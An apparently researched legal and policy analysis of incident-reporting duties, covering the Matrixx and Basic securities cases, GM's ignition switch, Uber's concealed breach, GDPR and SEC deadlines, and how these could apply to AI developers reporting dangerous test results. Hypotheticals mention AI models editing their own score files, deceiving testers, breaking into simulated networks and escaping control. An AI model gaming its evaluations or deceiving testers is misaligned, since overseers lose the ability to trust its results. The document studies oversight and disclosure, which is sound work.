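Suppose a drug company is worth $1 billion, and $700 million of that comes from one drug. A few reports of harm suggest a 5% chance that the company will have to withdraw the drug, an expected loss of $35 million. The company also has a 90% chance of having to spend $5 million on new packaging, an expected loss of $4.5 million. If it told investors only about likely events, it would mention the packaging and leave out the possible withdrawal, although the expected loss from withdrawal is almost eight times as large. If further reports raised the chance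 of withdrawal to 15%, the expected loss would rise to $105 million, even though the drug would still probably stay on sale.

The multiplication doesn't show whether $35 million is enough to be material. The legal commentary *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* notes that the Court set no threshold, and warns that jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. An estimate dated before the event would protect a company that had honestly put the risk at 5% and expose one that had put it at 40% and said nothing.

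Securities law doesn't require companies to disclose every material fact. The rule at issue in both cases, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. Matrixx would have been harder to sue if it had said nothing about whether Zicam caused loss of smell, but it had issued a press release suggesting that studies had ruled this out, when it had run no such studies.

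Shareholders must also show that the company had a guilty state of mind. National Law Review's *United States Supreme Court Reiterates Materiality Standard* explains that a claim can go ahead only if the inference of guilt is at least as compelling as any innocent inference from the alleged facts. An innocent explanation can therefore defeat the claim if it fits those facts better than the shareholders' account.

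### A result seen in a few test runs

AI developers face a similar problem when a model does something dangerous in a few runs out of hundreds. Matrixx supports treating such a result as potentially important even if it isn't statistically significant, and Basic supports giving a rare result more weight when the possible harm is grave. A developer would have to consider which test produced the result, what the logs show and how serious the consequences could be, and couldn't dismiss the result just because it was unusual.

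A rare test result is stronger evidence than a rare report of harm in one respect, because its cause is usually clearer. Somebody who loses her sense of smell after using Zicam may have lost it because of her cold. When a model breaks into a mock network, the log normally shows that the model did it, so even one success proves that it can. More runs mainly show how often it succeeds. An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Success on a mock network still may not carry over to a real one.

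A developer can also repeat many tests within hours, while a drug company may have to wait months for more patients. A long delay for further investigation is therefore harder for the developer to defend, although some evaluations take weeks or need scarce experts.

The securities tests measure importance to investors, so they are a poor guide to public danger. Zicam's side effect threatened products that brought in most of Matrixx's revenue. If those products had brought in only 1%, the same reports might not have been material, even though the risk to users would have been the same. A large AI developer could find that a model helps people make a poison and reasonably expect little effect on its share price. Investors also need public disclosure, which is often unsuitable for dangerous test results. The tests contain no deadline, although the Securities and Exchange Commission has since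 set one for disclosing material cyber incidents.

If materiality depended on harm to the public instead of investors' losses, even a one-in-a-million chance that a model would contribute to thousands of deaths could look material, and a developer that reported every such possibility would overwhelm officials with reports. Section 312.32 avoids this by requiring evidence that "suggests" a significant risk, so a merely imagined harm doesn't count. A regulator using this standard for AI tests would still have to explain what kind of evidence is enough, but it wouldn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

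## Cars: the General Motors ignition switch and a defect classed as an inconvenience

American carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect, but the five days start when someone, usually the company, determines that the defect is related to safety. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to make that determination about an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car and disable its airbags. GM's engineers knew that the cars were stalling, but in 2004 they classed the fault as a matter of "customer convenience".

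### A clock that starts with the company's decision

*49 C.F.R. Part 573*, a regulation of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires a manufacturer to report each defect that either it or the head of the agency determines to be related to safety. The first report is due within five days and has to identify the manufacturer and the vehicles and describe the defect. Other details can follow, so the company doesn't need to have a repair ready. The limit was also five days in 1971, when the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15, as Carter (1971) noted in *FMVSR Interpretation*, a letter from the agency.

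NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), its settlement with GM, summarises the statute behind the regulation. A company that learns of a defect must report it only if it also "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety.

Suppose engineers suspect in March that a brake part is dangerous, but the committee that decides on recalls doesn't meet until June. Read literally, the rule gives the company until five working days after the June meeting to report. An earlier meeting would have meant an earlier deadline, so the rule gives the company a reason to put off the meeting. The 15-day deadline for drug companies' reports starts in a similar way, but the drug rule also requires companies to investigate promptly.

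The words "in good faith" offer some protection, because a company that has privately concluded a part is dangerous can't honestly claim to be still deciding. But an official would need evidence of that conclusion. NHTSA can also make its own determination if it has the facts.

### How the fault got its label

In March 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*, by Weinstein and Wild, reproduces the opening pages of his report.

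In 2002 a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that was far below the company's own specification and turned too easily. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, especially if it hung on a heavy key ring. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. GM had designed the airbags not to deploy in most circumstances when the key was in "off" or "accessory", so that they wouldn't injure people in parked cars. If the key slipped just before a crash, the airbags therefore might not deploy.

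The engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 didn't know the switch problem could affect the airbags, and they saw a stall as an annoyance, according to Valukas's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice that mentioned the weak switch and the possibility of a stall, and told them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. GM didn't send the notice to customers, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014).

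Once GM had classed the fault as a convenience problem, its committees asked whether each possible fix was worth the money. The report argues that cost would not have mattered if they had recognised a safety defect. A presentation in March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. No committee changed the classification between 2004 and 2006.

Despite being classed as an inconvenience, the fault did reach GM's safety staff once. The Product Investigations group, whose job was to find and fix safety problems, opened an inquiry in 2005, but it made the same mistake and closed the inquiry within a month after finding nothing to remedy.

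The classification was also hard to correct because engineers who believed they had a convenience problem had little reason to check what else happened when the key turned. Without that check, they had no evidence that the problem was more serious. Since nobody had determined that the defect was related to safety, the five-day reporting period never began. OpenAI's practice of treating misalignment as research and security breaches as incidents carried a similar risk, because the research label led to a slower procedure.

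A companion NHTSA rule partly addresses the problem of mild labels. It requires carmakers to send the agency copies of notices about "customer satisfaction" campaigns that involve repairs or replacements, so officials receive the notices whatever the company calls the campaign. Officials still have to read them and work out what they mean.

### Knowledge divided within the company

Different people at GM, and some outside it, held different parts of the explanation:

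| When | Who | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The engineer who approved the switch | It was below GM's specification |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers and committees | The key could turn and stall a moving car |
| 2006 | The engineer who approved the switch | He had authorised a stiffer switch under the same part number |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper and a team from Indiana University | The weak switch could explain why airbags had failed in a crash |
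| From 2007 | GM staff working on crash claims | Airbags were failing in Chevrolet Cobalts |
| By 2011 | GM's outside lawyers | GM might owe punitive damages for years of inaction |
| 2013 | An expert working for a crash victim's lawyer | Older and newer switches were different inside |

MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the trooper found five complaints to regulators about Cobalts stalling on the road, and a 2006 bulletin in which GM had described the switch problem to its dealers. From this limited evidence he worked out that the ignition had slipped before the crash and disabled the airbags. GM had an electronic copy of his report in its files from 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

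The unchanged part number caused further delay. Crash data looked much better for cars from model year 2008 onwards, but investigators believed that all the cars had the same switch, so they looked for more complicated causes. The engineer told them he had never changed it, which was untrue. They could have settled the question by taking apart an old switch and a new one, but the outside expert eventually did that. GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

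It is hard to say when a company "knows" something here. EPA's rule for chemicals treats a company as knowing whatever any suitably qualified employee has learned. That might not have helped much in 2005, because the engineers who knew about the stalls didn't understand the airbags. By 2007, GM would have done badly under EPA's prudent-person test, because a state trooper had connected the stalls to the airbags, partly from one of GM's own bulletins.

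An AI developer can divide its knowledge in the same way. One team might see a model edit its score file while another relies on the scores to judge the model safe. Neither team may see anything to report.

### Words that engineers were told to avoid

NHTSA attached to the consent order a set of training slides that GM had used in January 2008. In them, GM told engineers to avoid a long list of "judgment words" in reports and presentations. Engineers had no need for some of these words, such as "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "safety", "defect", "dangerous" and "problem". Engineers were supposed to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design".

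Part of the advice was sensible. Instead of comments such as "scary for the customer", the slides recommended specific descriptions, such as wipers that ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes, which are certainly more useful to whoever has to fix the wipers. However, the slides also listed "This is a safety and security issue" as an unhelpful comment. The reporting duty depends on a decision that a defect is related to safety, and a company whose engineers avoid the words "defect" and "safety" will have few documents showing that anyone made that decision.

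The slides came four years after GM classed the switch defect as an inconvenience, so they can't explain that decision, but they do affect how much a later investigator can learn. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, some employees said they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want a paper trail. If a company has discouraged people from writing things down, the lack of a memo admitting a danger is poor evidence that nobody saw the danger.

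### Pretext, honest error or bad organisation

Valukas blamed individual mistakes, poor management and "byzantine committee structures". According to General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely 'Thorough,' 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Valukas Report* (2014), he found no conspiracy or cover-up. In *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy*, Murphy (2014) told a House hearing that, by Valukas's account, GM failed through incompetence.

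In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a "corporate defense against criminal charges" and said it left out documents showing that GM's top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the group also objected that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls.

The report's independence is also open to question. Valukas's firm was GM's outside counsel, and the U.S. Department of Justice addressed its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2015) with GM to Valukas and two of his colleagues. But his findings were unflattering to GM, and he told the Senate that it was for others to judge witnesses' credibility and any criminal guilt.

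The label was most likely an honest error. The engineers chose it at the time, and GM told thousands of people outside the company about the stalling, or at least enough dealers that secrecy can't have been the aim. It was still a bad error, because losing the engine, power steering and power brakes on a motorway is dangerous even if the airbags work. The engineers could have seen a safety problem without understanding the airbags. If the Center for Auto Safety is right about senior management, the label also departed from GM's own view of stalling, though the engineers who chose it may not have known this.

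Bad organisation better explains why the error lasted. GM already had the reports and databases that could have corrected it, but nobody had the job of putting them together. Bad organisation doesn't explain the part number as well. Valukas concluded that leaving the number unchanged had concealed the new switch, and the engineer later denied the change to the switch.

*General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, a summary by the Transportation Department's inspector general, says GM admitted failing to disclose the potentially lethal defect from spring 2012 until about February 2014. Even an honest mistake in classifying the defect in 2004 could hardly excuse this silence, because by 2012 the company had learned what was wrong with the classification.

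### The civil penalty and the criminal case

GM's first report of the defect, on 7 February 2014, covered 619,122 cars. Two more reports by the end of March brought the American total to 2,190,934. In the consent order that May, GM admitted that it had failed to notify NHTSA within five working days and agreed to pay $35 million. Because of that admission, nobody had to rule on whether the five days began only with GM's formal decision, shortly before the first report, as GM might have argued.

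The $35 million penalty was the legal maximum for a related series of violations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* described it as the highest civil penalty ever to result from an NHTSA recall investigation. The law allowed $7,000 for each car, so GM would have reached the cap with 5,000 cars. The penalty came to about $16 for each car recalled. GM also had to pay $7,000 a day for failing to answer NHTSA's questions fully by an April deadline.

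The civil penalty didn't depend on why GM had been late, and the order makes no finding on whether the company lied, blundered or was badly organised. NHTSA's own mistakes didn't reduce the penalty either. House committee staff found that the agency had "ample information" to identify a possible defect as early as 2007 but had not explored the link in the trooper's report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014).

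The reason for GM's silence mattered a great deal in the criminal case. The consent order had left GM open to prosecution, and in September 2015 federal prosecutors charged it with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, almost 26 times the civil penalty, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case while it met their conditions. GM admitted failing to disclose the defect only from 2012 onward, which leaves out the years when its engineers may honestly have believed the defect was just an inconvenience.

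GM's later conduct also helped it. Michigan Public (2015) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told employees the company's cooperation had persuaded the Justice Department to defer prosecution. But Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said GM had "actively concealed the truth".

When it settled, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). GM's victim compensation fund ultimately accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, out of 4,343 claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). These were decisions about compensation, not court findings on what caused each crash.

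### What GM had to change

The consent order's most direct remedy for the delay was to bar GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the precise cause of a defect or a way to repair it. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from delaying its decision on whether to report until it understood why a model had misbehaved.

NHTSA also arranged to hear about problems before GM had reached a decision about them. Every month for a year, GM had to give the agency a list of the safety-related issues its investigators were considering for cars already on the road. GM and the agency also had to meet monthly to discuss new bulletins to dealers and frequent warranty claims. If these terms had applied in 2005, NHTSA would probably have heard about the switch through the short investigation or the notice to dealers, whatever GM had called the problem.

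GM had to cut the number of steps before a recall decision, share information better between departments and improve its analysis of complaints. It had to maintain a process for employees to report safety concerns, enforce its ban on retaliation, and train staff to discuss defects openly. In the new training, it had to disavow the kind of advice in the 2008 slides. Prosecutors added an independent monitor to review GM's recall processes, its sharing of engineering data and its public statements on safety. The company itself dismissed or parted with 15 employees and created a programme called Speak Up for Safety.

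Most of GM's obligations under the consent order lasted three years or less. The duty to send monthly lists ended after one year, and NHTSA could extend the monthly meetings up to the order's three-year limit. The ban on delaying recall meetings, the reporting process for employees and the new training had no end date. After three years, officials would again depend largely on GM to decide when a defect was related to safety.

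## Data breaches: Uber's concealed hack and the rules on late notice

Companies that hold personal data must often report its theft to a regulator within a few days. After hackers stole data from Uber in 2016, the ride-hailing company stayed silent for a year and paid the thieves to sign an agreement that described the theft as research. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of two crimes for covering up the breach. Under newer rules, the EU requires a company that reports late to give its reasons with the report, and American securities law lets a company postpone disclosure on security grounds only if the Attorney General agrees first.

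### A second hack during an open inquiry

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in code that was public online and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber's data security. In May 2015 it demanded details of any other unauthorised access to users' personal information, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

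Sullivan had joined Uber a month earlier. He supervised its answers to the FTC and testified under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had stolen Uber's data. They had found the same type of key in a similar way and used it to download records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 November 2016 | The hackers contact Sullivan |
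| December 2016 | Uber pays them $100,000 in bitcoin |
| January 2017 | Uber identifies the hackers and has them sign again in their real names |
| August 2017 | The FTC announces a settlement with Uber, unaware of the second breach |
| November 2017 | Uber's new management discloses the breach |
| October 2022 | A jury convicts Sullivan |

Uber could hardly argue that the new breach was too minor or too different to mention, because it had the same cause as the breach under investigation and affected far more people. Some of the stolen data was also unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that it encrypted such data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld Sullivan's conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). According to the opinion, Sullivan kept approving statements about encryption that the breach had shown to be wrong. He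 and his team also recognised that the breach would look bad in light of what Uber had already told the FTC.

### A payment presented as a bug bounty

Companies use bug bounty programmes to pay outside researchers who find security flaws and report them responsibly. Uber normally paid no more than $10,000 through its programme. These hackers had taken the data and then demanded a six-figure sum, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces Expanded Settlement with Uber*.

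Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him how to fit the breach into the programme. Clark developed a theory under which Uber would treat the hackers as its agents, so there would be no unauthorised access to disclose. In return for the money, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark said that when he pointed out that this was inaccurate, Sullivan told him to leave it in.

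Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he didn't tell the company's general counsel. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

The FTC withdrew its settlement and negotiated a stricter one. In announcing the new settlement, the FTC (2018) distinguished people who responsibly disclose flaws from those who maliciously exploit them to access personal data. Uber's chief information security officer had already conceded to a Senate committee in February 2018 that the payment was inconsistent with the bounty programme, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online service.

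Under the new settlement, Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to tell the FTC about certain future breaches. It also had to keep records of bug bounty reports about flaws that might have given someone access to consumers' data. Those records would help officials spot another breach mislabeled as a bug bounty report.

### Whether a later agreement can authorise an earlier hack

One of Sullivan's convictions was for misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime, actively concealing it and failing to report it. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the hackers had committed such a crime. The prosecutors relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it.

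Sullivan argued that Uber's agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so it was no longer the felony he was accused of concealing. Nobody claimed that Uber had given them permission beforehand.

The court rejected this argument, starting with the statute's grammar. "Without authorization" modifies the present-tense verb "accesses", so a court must ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access. The hackers had none, and McKeown wrote that their crime "could not be laundered through an NDA".

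The court also considered what would happen if companies could authorise access retroactively. A company with that power could presumably withdraw permission retroactively too. An honest researcher who had followed the programme's rules might then become a criminal after the fact, and fewer people would risk reporting flaws. Retroactive permission would also help thieves, who could download data, demand a ransom and insist on being given permission as part of the deal.

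Sullivan had a second argument, which was that he reasonably believed the agreement had made the access lawful. If so, he lacked the knowledge that misprision requires. The court found that the evidence didn't support him:

- He accepted that he had believed the access was unauthorised when it happened.
- The agreement left out the download. If its purpose had been to authorise what the hackers did, it would have described what they did.
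- A year later he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi, and Uber's lawyers used the same word.

He had also worked in a federal prosecutors' unit on computer hacking and had helped prosecute a case under the same Act, so a jury could infer that he recognised a felony.

The ruling on Sullivan's belief is narrower than the ruling on the statute, because an appeals court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks only whether a rational jury could have convicted. Some testimony favoured Sullivan and showed that the bounty theory predated his legal defence. Clark said he had advised the team that it could treat the incident as an authorised bounty if it secured the data, made sure nobody had spread it further and got a signed agreement, and he thought it had met those conditions.

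The Uber case shows a problem with relying on dated records alone. Uber adopted the bug bounty label after the hack but while it was deciding to stay silent, so the label was not a post-hoc justification in the usual sense. The company also had signed paperwork from the time, but the paperwork contained a false statement, which investigators could expose by comparing it with what Uber's staff knew when they wrote it.

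If an AI developer's model broke into a real hospital's network during a test, the developer could similarly pay the hospital to sign a contract describing the break-in as a security check. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the contract would not change whether the model had permission when it entered. The ruling interprets one hacking statute and doesn't settle what an AI reporting law means. Still, the same reasoning would suit California's exception for deception during an evaluation "designed" to elicit it, since a test's design is set before the company runs it.

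### When silence becomes a crime

Sullivan's other conviction, for obstructing a federal proceeding, depended on the FTC's open inquiry. Prosecutors had to show that a proceeding was pending, that he knew about it and that he corruptly tried to impede it. Under the law, acting corruptly can include withholding information for an improper purpose.

Sullivan argued that silence can't be obstruction unless the silent person has a duty to speak, and that any duty to inform the FTC belonged to Uber. The Ninth Circuit left open whether prosecutors must prove a personal duty. It held that a jury that found he had withheld the information to influence the inquiry must also have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break its duty. His conviction stood even though he had told Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the breach. An executive who keeps a reportable finding from the company's lawyers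 and regulators may therefore be criminally liable even if the reporting statute names only the company.

However, a developer that finds an alarming ability while testing its model commits neither crime by keeping quiet if it owes no report and faces no inquiry. Obstruction under this statute requires an official proceeding, and a letter from two members of Congress, like the one OpenAI reportedly refused to answer, probably isn't one. Misprision requires an underlying felony and an act of concealment.

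In May 2023 Sullivan received a light sentence of three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, although obstruction alone carried up to five years in prison. The judge didn't accept loyalty to an employer as an excuse. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) quotes him as saying that concealment of this kind "just can't be excused", and that he would send the next defendant in a similar case to prison. The brief presents the government's side, but it takes these remarks from the sentencing transcript.

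Sullivan appears to have been the first corporate executive prosecuted for his response to a data breach by criminals, according to Sidley's *Uber Data Breach Results in Corporate Cooperation and Executive Conviction*. Uber avoided prosecution under a July 2022 agreement in which prosecutors credited its new management's disclosure and cooperation. It had earlier paid $148 million to settle with the states over the same breach.

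The case ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's appeal (*Order List*, 2026). His petition concerned the jury instructions on obstruction, so the refusal is not a ruling on the bug bounty argument.

### The European rule that a late notice must explain itself

Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires the company responsible for personal data to notify its regulator of a breach without undue delay and, "where feasible", within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company does not have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches.

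A notice that arrives after 72 hours must include the reasons for the delay. The article neither lists acceptable reasons nor rules any out. But it lets a company send the facts in stages if it doesn't have them all yet, so an unfinished investigation is a weak excuse for sending nothing.

A company that must explain its delay in the notice may still give reasons that no one held at the time, but it has to commit to one account before it knows which points the regulator will question. Article 33 also requires the company to document every breach, including any it considers harmless and decides not to report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedy in enough detail for the regulator to check compliance. The American state AI laws don't require a developer to keep such a record when it decides that an event is not a critical safety incident.

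The Irish regulator applied these rules to Twitter in December 2020. A flaw in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public when they changed their account's email address. Twitter estimated that the flaw had affected 88,726 people in Europe since September 2017, according to Hunton's *Irish DPA Issues €450,000 Fine Against Twitter for Data Breach*. An outsider reported the flaw through Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018, which is the normal use of such a programme.

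Twitter's Irish company was legally responsible for European users' data, but its American parent handled the report. Lawyers at the parent recognised a possible data breach on 3 January 2019. Staff then failed to follow the procedure for involving the group's data protection officer, who heard about the breach on 7 January. The Irish company notified the regulator the next day.

Twitter argued that the Irish company had become aware of the breach only on 7 January, so its notice was on time. The regulator answered that the company should have known by 3 January, which put the deadline at 6 January. A company can't get extra time to report because its contractor or parent was slow to pass on the news, because that would give the longest deadlines to companies with the worst internal communication.

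Twitter also blamed the delay on staffing over the Christmas holidays. That may well have been true, but a company that handles personal data all year has to be able to report a breach at any time of year. The regulator did allow some time for staff to work out what the bug report meant, because it counted the reporting period from 3 January instead of 26 December.

Twitter had not properly documented why the news took so long to reach its Irish company or how staff had assessed the risk to users. The Data Protection Commission (2020), the Irish regulator, treated the inadequate documentation as an infringement separate from the late notice. Twitter could explain itself during the inquiry, but this did not make up for what its records had left out.

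The €450,000 fine was the regulator's largest under the GDPR at the time, though the law allowed up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A small fine seems reasonable, since Twitter was perhaps two days late and had come forward on its own. The case was also the first to go through the GDPR's procedure for settling disputes between national regulators, according to The D&O Diary's *In First for U.S. Tech Firm, Twitter Hit with GDPR Fine* (2020).

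The Twitter decision would be useful in AI cases because AI developers also divide their work between companies. If an outside laboratory finds that a model has deceived its testers and takes two weeks to tell the developer, a regulator following the decision could ask why the developer hadn't arranged to hear sooner. It could ask the same question if the developer's own test team never told its legal team.

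### A deadline for deciding what is material

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a different kind of deadline in July 2023. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which public companies use to announce important events, requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. As in the Matrixx case, information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

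If the deadline depended only on when a company decided that an incident was material, the company could delay reporting by delaying that decision, as the American rule on car defects allows. The SEC therefore also requires the company to make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not put off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members, or rewrite its incident procedures to give itself more time to decide. It may also have to decide before it has all the facts, for instance when it already knows that an intruder has reached its most important systems. It can add missing information later in an amended filing.

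Suppose a company discovers a serious break-in on 1 March, and its committee could meet within a week but waits until June. The four days start in June, but the company has already broken the rule by delaying the meeting. An investigator can compare the company's conduct with its usual practice, which is easier than proving what its managers thought. The comparison doesn't work as well in a new field, because a developer that has never had to assess a model's escape has no usual practice to compare against.

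The rule covers only companies that report to the SEC, so it wouldn't have applied to Uber in 2016, when the company was still private.

### Delay that the government approves in advance

Item 1.05 also allows a company to postpone disclosure if the Attorney General determines that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days on national security grounds. Any longer delay needs the SEC's approval.

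The company has to apply quickly, normally through the FBI, which warns that it will refuse a request if the company doesn't report the incident immediately after deciding that it is material. A company that stays silent for two months and then cites a security reason is too late.

AT&T used the procedure in 2024. It learned on 19 April that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records, and later confirmed that the stolen data included records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it heard of the claim. Officials outside the company examined the security reason for the delay twice while it was under way, so nobody has to guess afterwards whether that reason was real.

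The grounds for delay are narrow and don't include embarrassment or an unfinished internal investigation. Under a rule like this one, AveXis would have had to tell an official in March 2019 that it feared two executives would interfere with the evidence. The official could then have judged whether that risk required withholding the information from the FDA.

An official asked to approve silence in advance may have reasons to prefer it, as Australian ministers' staff did when they worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they could. If the request is urgent, the official also has little time to check the company's claims.

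The procedure for requesting a delay suits public disclosure better than confidential reports to a regulator. AT&T had to tell the government about the theft to ask for a delay, so officials knew about it long before customers did. An AI developer required to report a dangerous test result confidentially would likewise alert the government to a problem by asking to delay the report. It would seldom have a good security reason to withhold the result from a regulator that could keep it secret, though it might have a very good reason to keep the details from the public until it had fixed the flaw.

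## What must be reported and when: the cases compared

The reporting rules for AI, chemicals, drugs, cars and data differ most in whether a report is due before anyone is harmed and whether the deadline runs from the company's own decision. The table covers the AI rules in force or enacted by late 2026, the older rules, and Representative Moran's bill, which Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Trigger | Is harm required? | Materiality test | Knowledge standard | Clock | Recipient |
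|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Release of a model with systemic risk | No | Relevance to four listed risks | None | By release, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office |
| EU incident report (Code of Practice) | Serious incident | Yes, but a serious cyber breach counts | List of harms | Awareness, including reasonable suspicion | 2 to 15 days | AI Office, sometimes national authorities |
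| California incident report | Critical safety incident | Yes, unless the model deceives its developer | Death, injury, catastrophic damage or materially increased catastrophic risk | Discovery (undefined) | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York and Illinois incident reports | As in California | As in California | As in California | Reasonable belief; in New York, also the company's determination | 72 hours | State agency; in Illinois, also the attorney general |
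| State summaries on internal use | Developer's assessment of catastrophic risk | No | Developer's judgement | None | Normally every three months | State agency |
| Moran's bill | Listed behaviours, abilities and thefts | No | Thresholds set by Commerce | Discovery | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce |
| Chemicals | Information about a substantial risk | No | Seriousness and likelihood of the effect | Information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion | 30 days from obtaining it | EPA |
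| Drug trials | Serious, unexpected reaction, or a worrying laboratory finding | Not for laboratory findings | Significant risk to people | Some evidence of a link | 15 days from determination; 7 from receipt if life-threatening or fatal | FDA and trial doctors |
| Cars | Safety defect | No | Relation to safety | Good-faith decision by the company, or one by the agency | 5 working days | NHTSA |
| Personal data (GDPR) | Data breach | No | Risk to people | Awareness, including what the company should have known | 72 hours | Data protection regulator |
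| Cyber incidents (SEC) | Material incident | No | Importance to investors | Company's determination, made without unreasonable delay | 4 business days | The public |

### One test result under the main rules

Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, can attack a simulated company network. The model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs, doing only what the testers asked. The test ends on Monday 1 February 2027. One engineer thinks the model is dangerous, while another thinks the network was easier to break into than any real one. A review panel settles the matter on 22 February, and the company plans to release the model on 1 September.

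The staff have good reason to disagree, because ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the model would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The runs also don't measure how much harder a real network would be.

In the EU, the result belongs in the model report, which is due by 1 September, or by 22 September if the AI Office allows the extra time. If the developer attached five of the ten runs at random, there would be a 1 in 12 chance of including none of the successes, so the Code's separate requirement for informative runs matters. Before September the developer probably has no duty to report, unless its staff already use the model in a way that counts as placing it on the market. Nothing that has happened is a serious incident under the Code.

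The state laws don't require an incident report either, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. The result might appear in a quarterly summary at the end of March, but only if the company assessed what it meant for internal use. Otherwise, a summary of it would first appear in the public report at release. The Illinois law may not apply at all, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates large developers' duties from January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

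Moran's bill and the older rules would produce much earlier dates if they covered the result:

| Rule | Latest report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's bill | 8 February or 1 March | "Discovery", which could mean the test or the panel's decision |
| Cars | 1 March | The panel decides that the problem is related to safety |
| Chemicals | 3 March | The company obtains the result |
| Drug trials | 9 March | The panel determines that the result suggests a significant risk |

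These dates assume that the panel agrees with the worried engineer. If it agrees with her colleague, the reporting periods for cars and drugs never begin, though an official who later saw the file could dispute the decision. The chemical rule would probably still require a report, since three successes reasonably support a conclusion of danger even if they don't prove it. Under Moran's bill, whether a report is required would depend on Commerce's thresholds and on whether an attack on a company network provides enough evidence about critical infrastructure.

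### Harm or hazard

A duty to report once harm has occurred is fairly easy to apply, because injuries and large losses are rare and hard to dispute. But officials will often have heard about them already. Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty instead on which information is most likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, as well as theft of a model and loss of control even when no harm follows.

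Under this approach, the 3-in-10 result would clearly matter if the company's previous model had never completed the attack. If every model on the market could do it, officials would learn little from the result. Because a score that is reportable one year could be routine the next, Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have a narrow power to revise the list of reportable events. They would keep the wide category for brief reports and require detailed disclosures only in a narrower set of cases.

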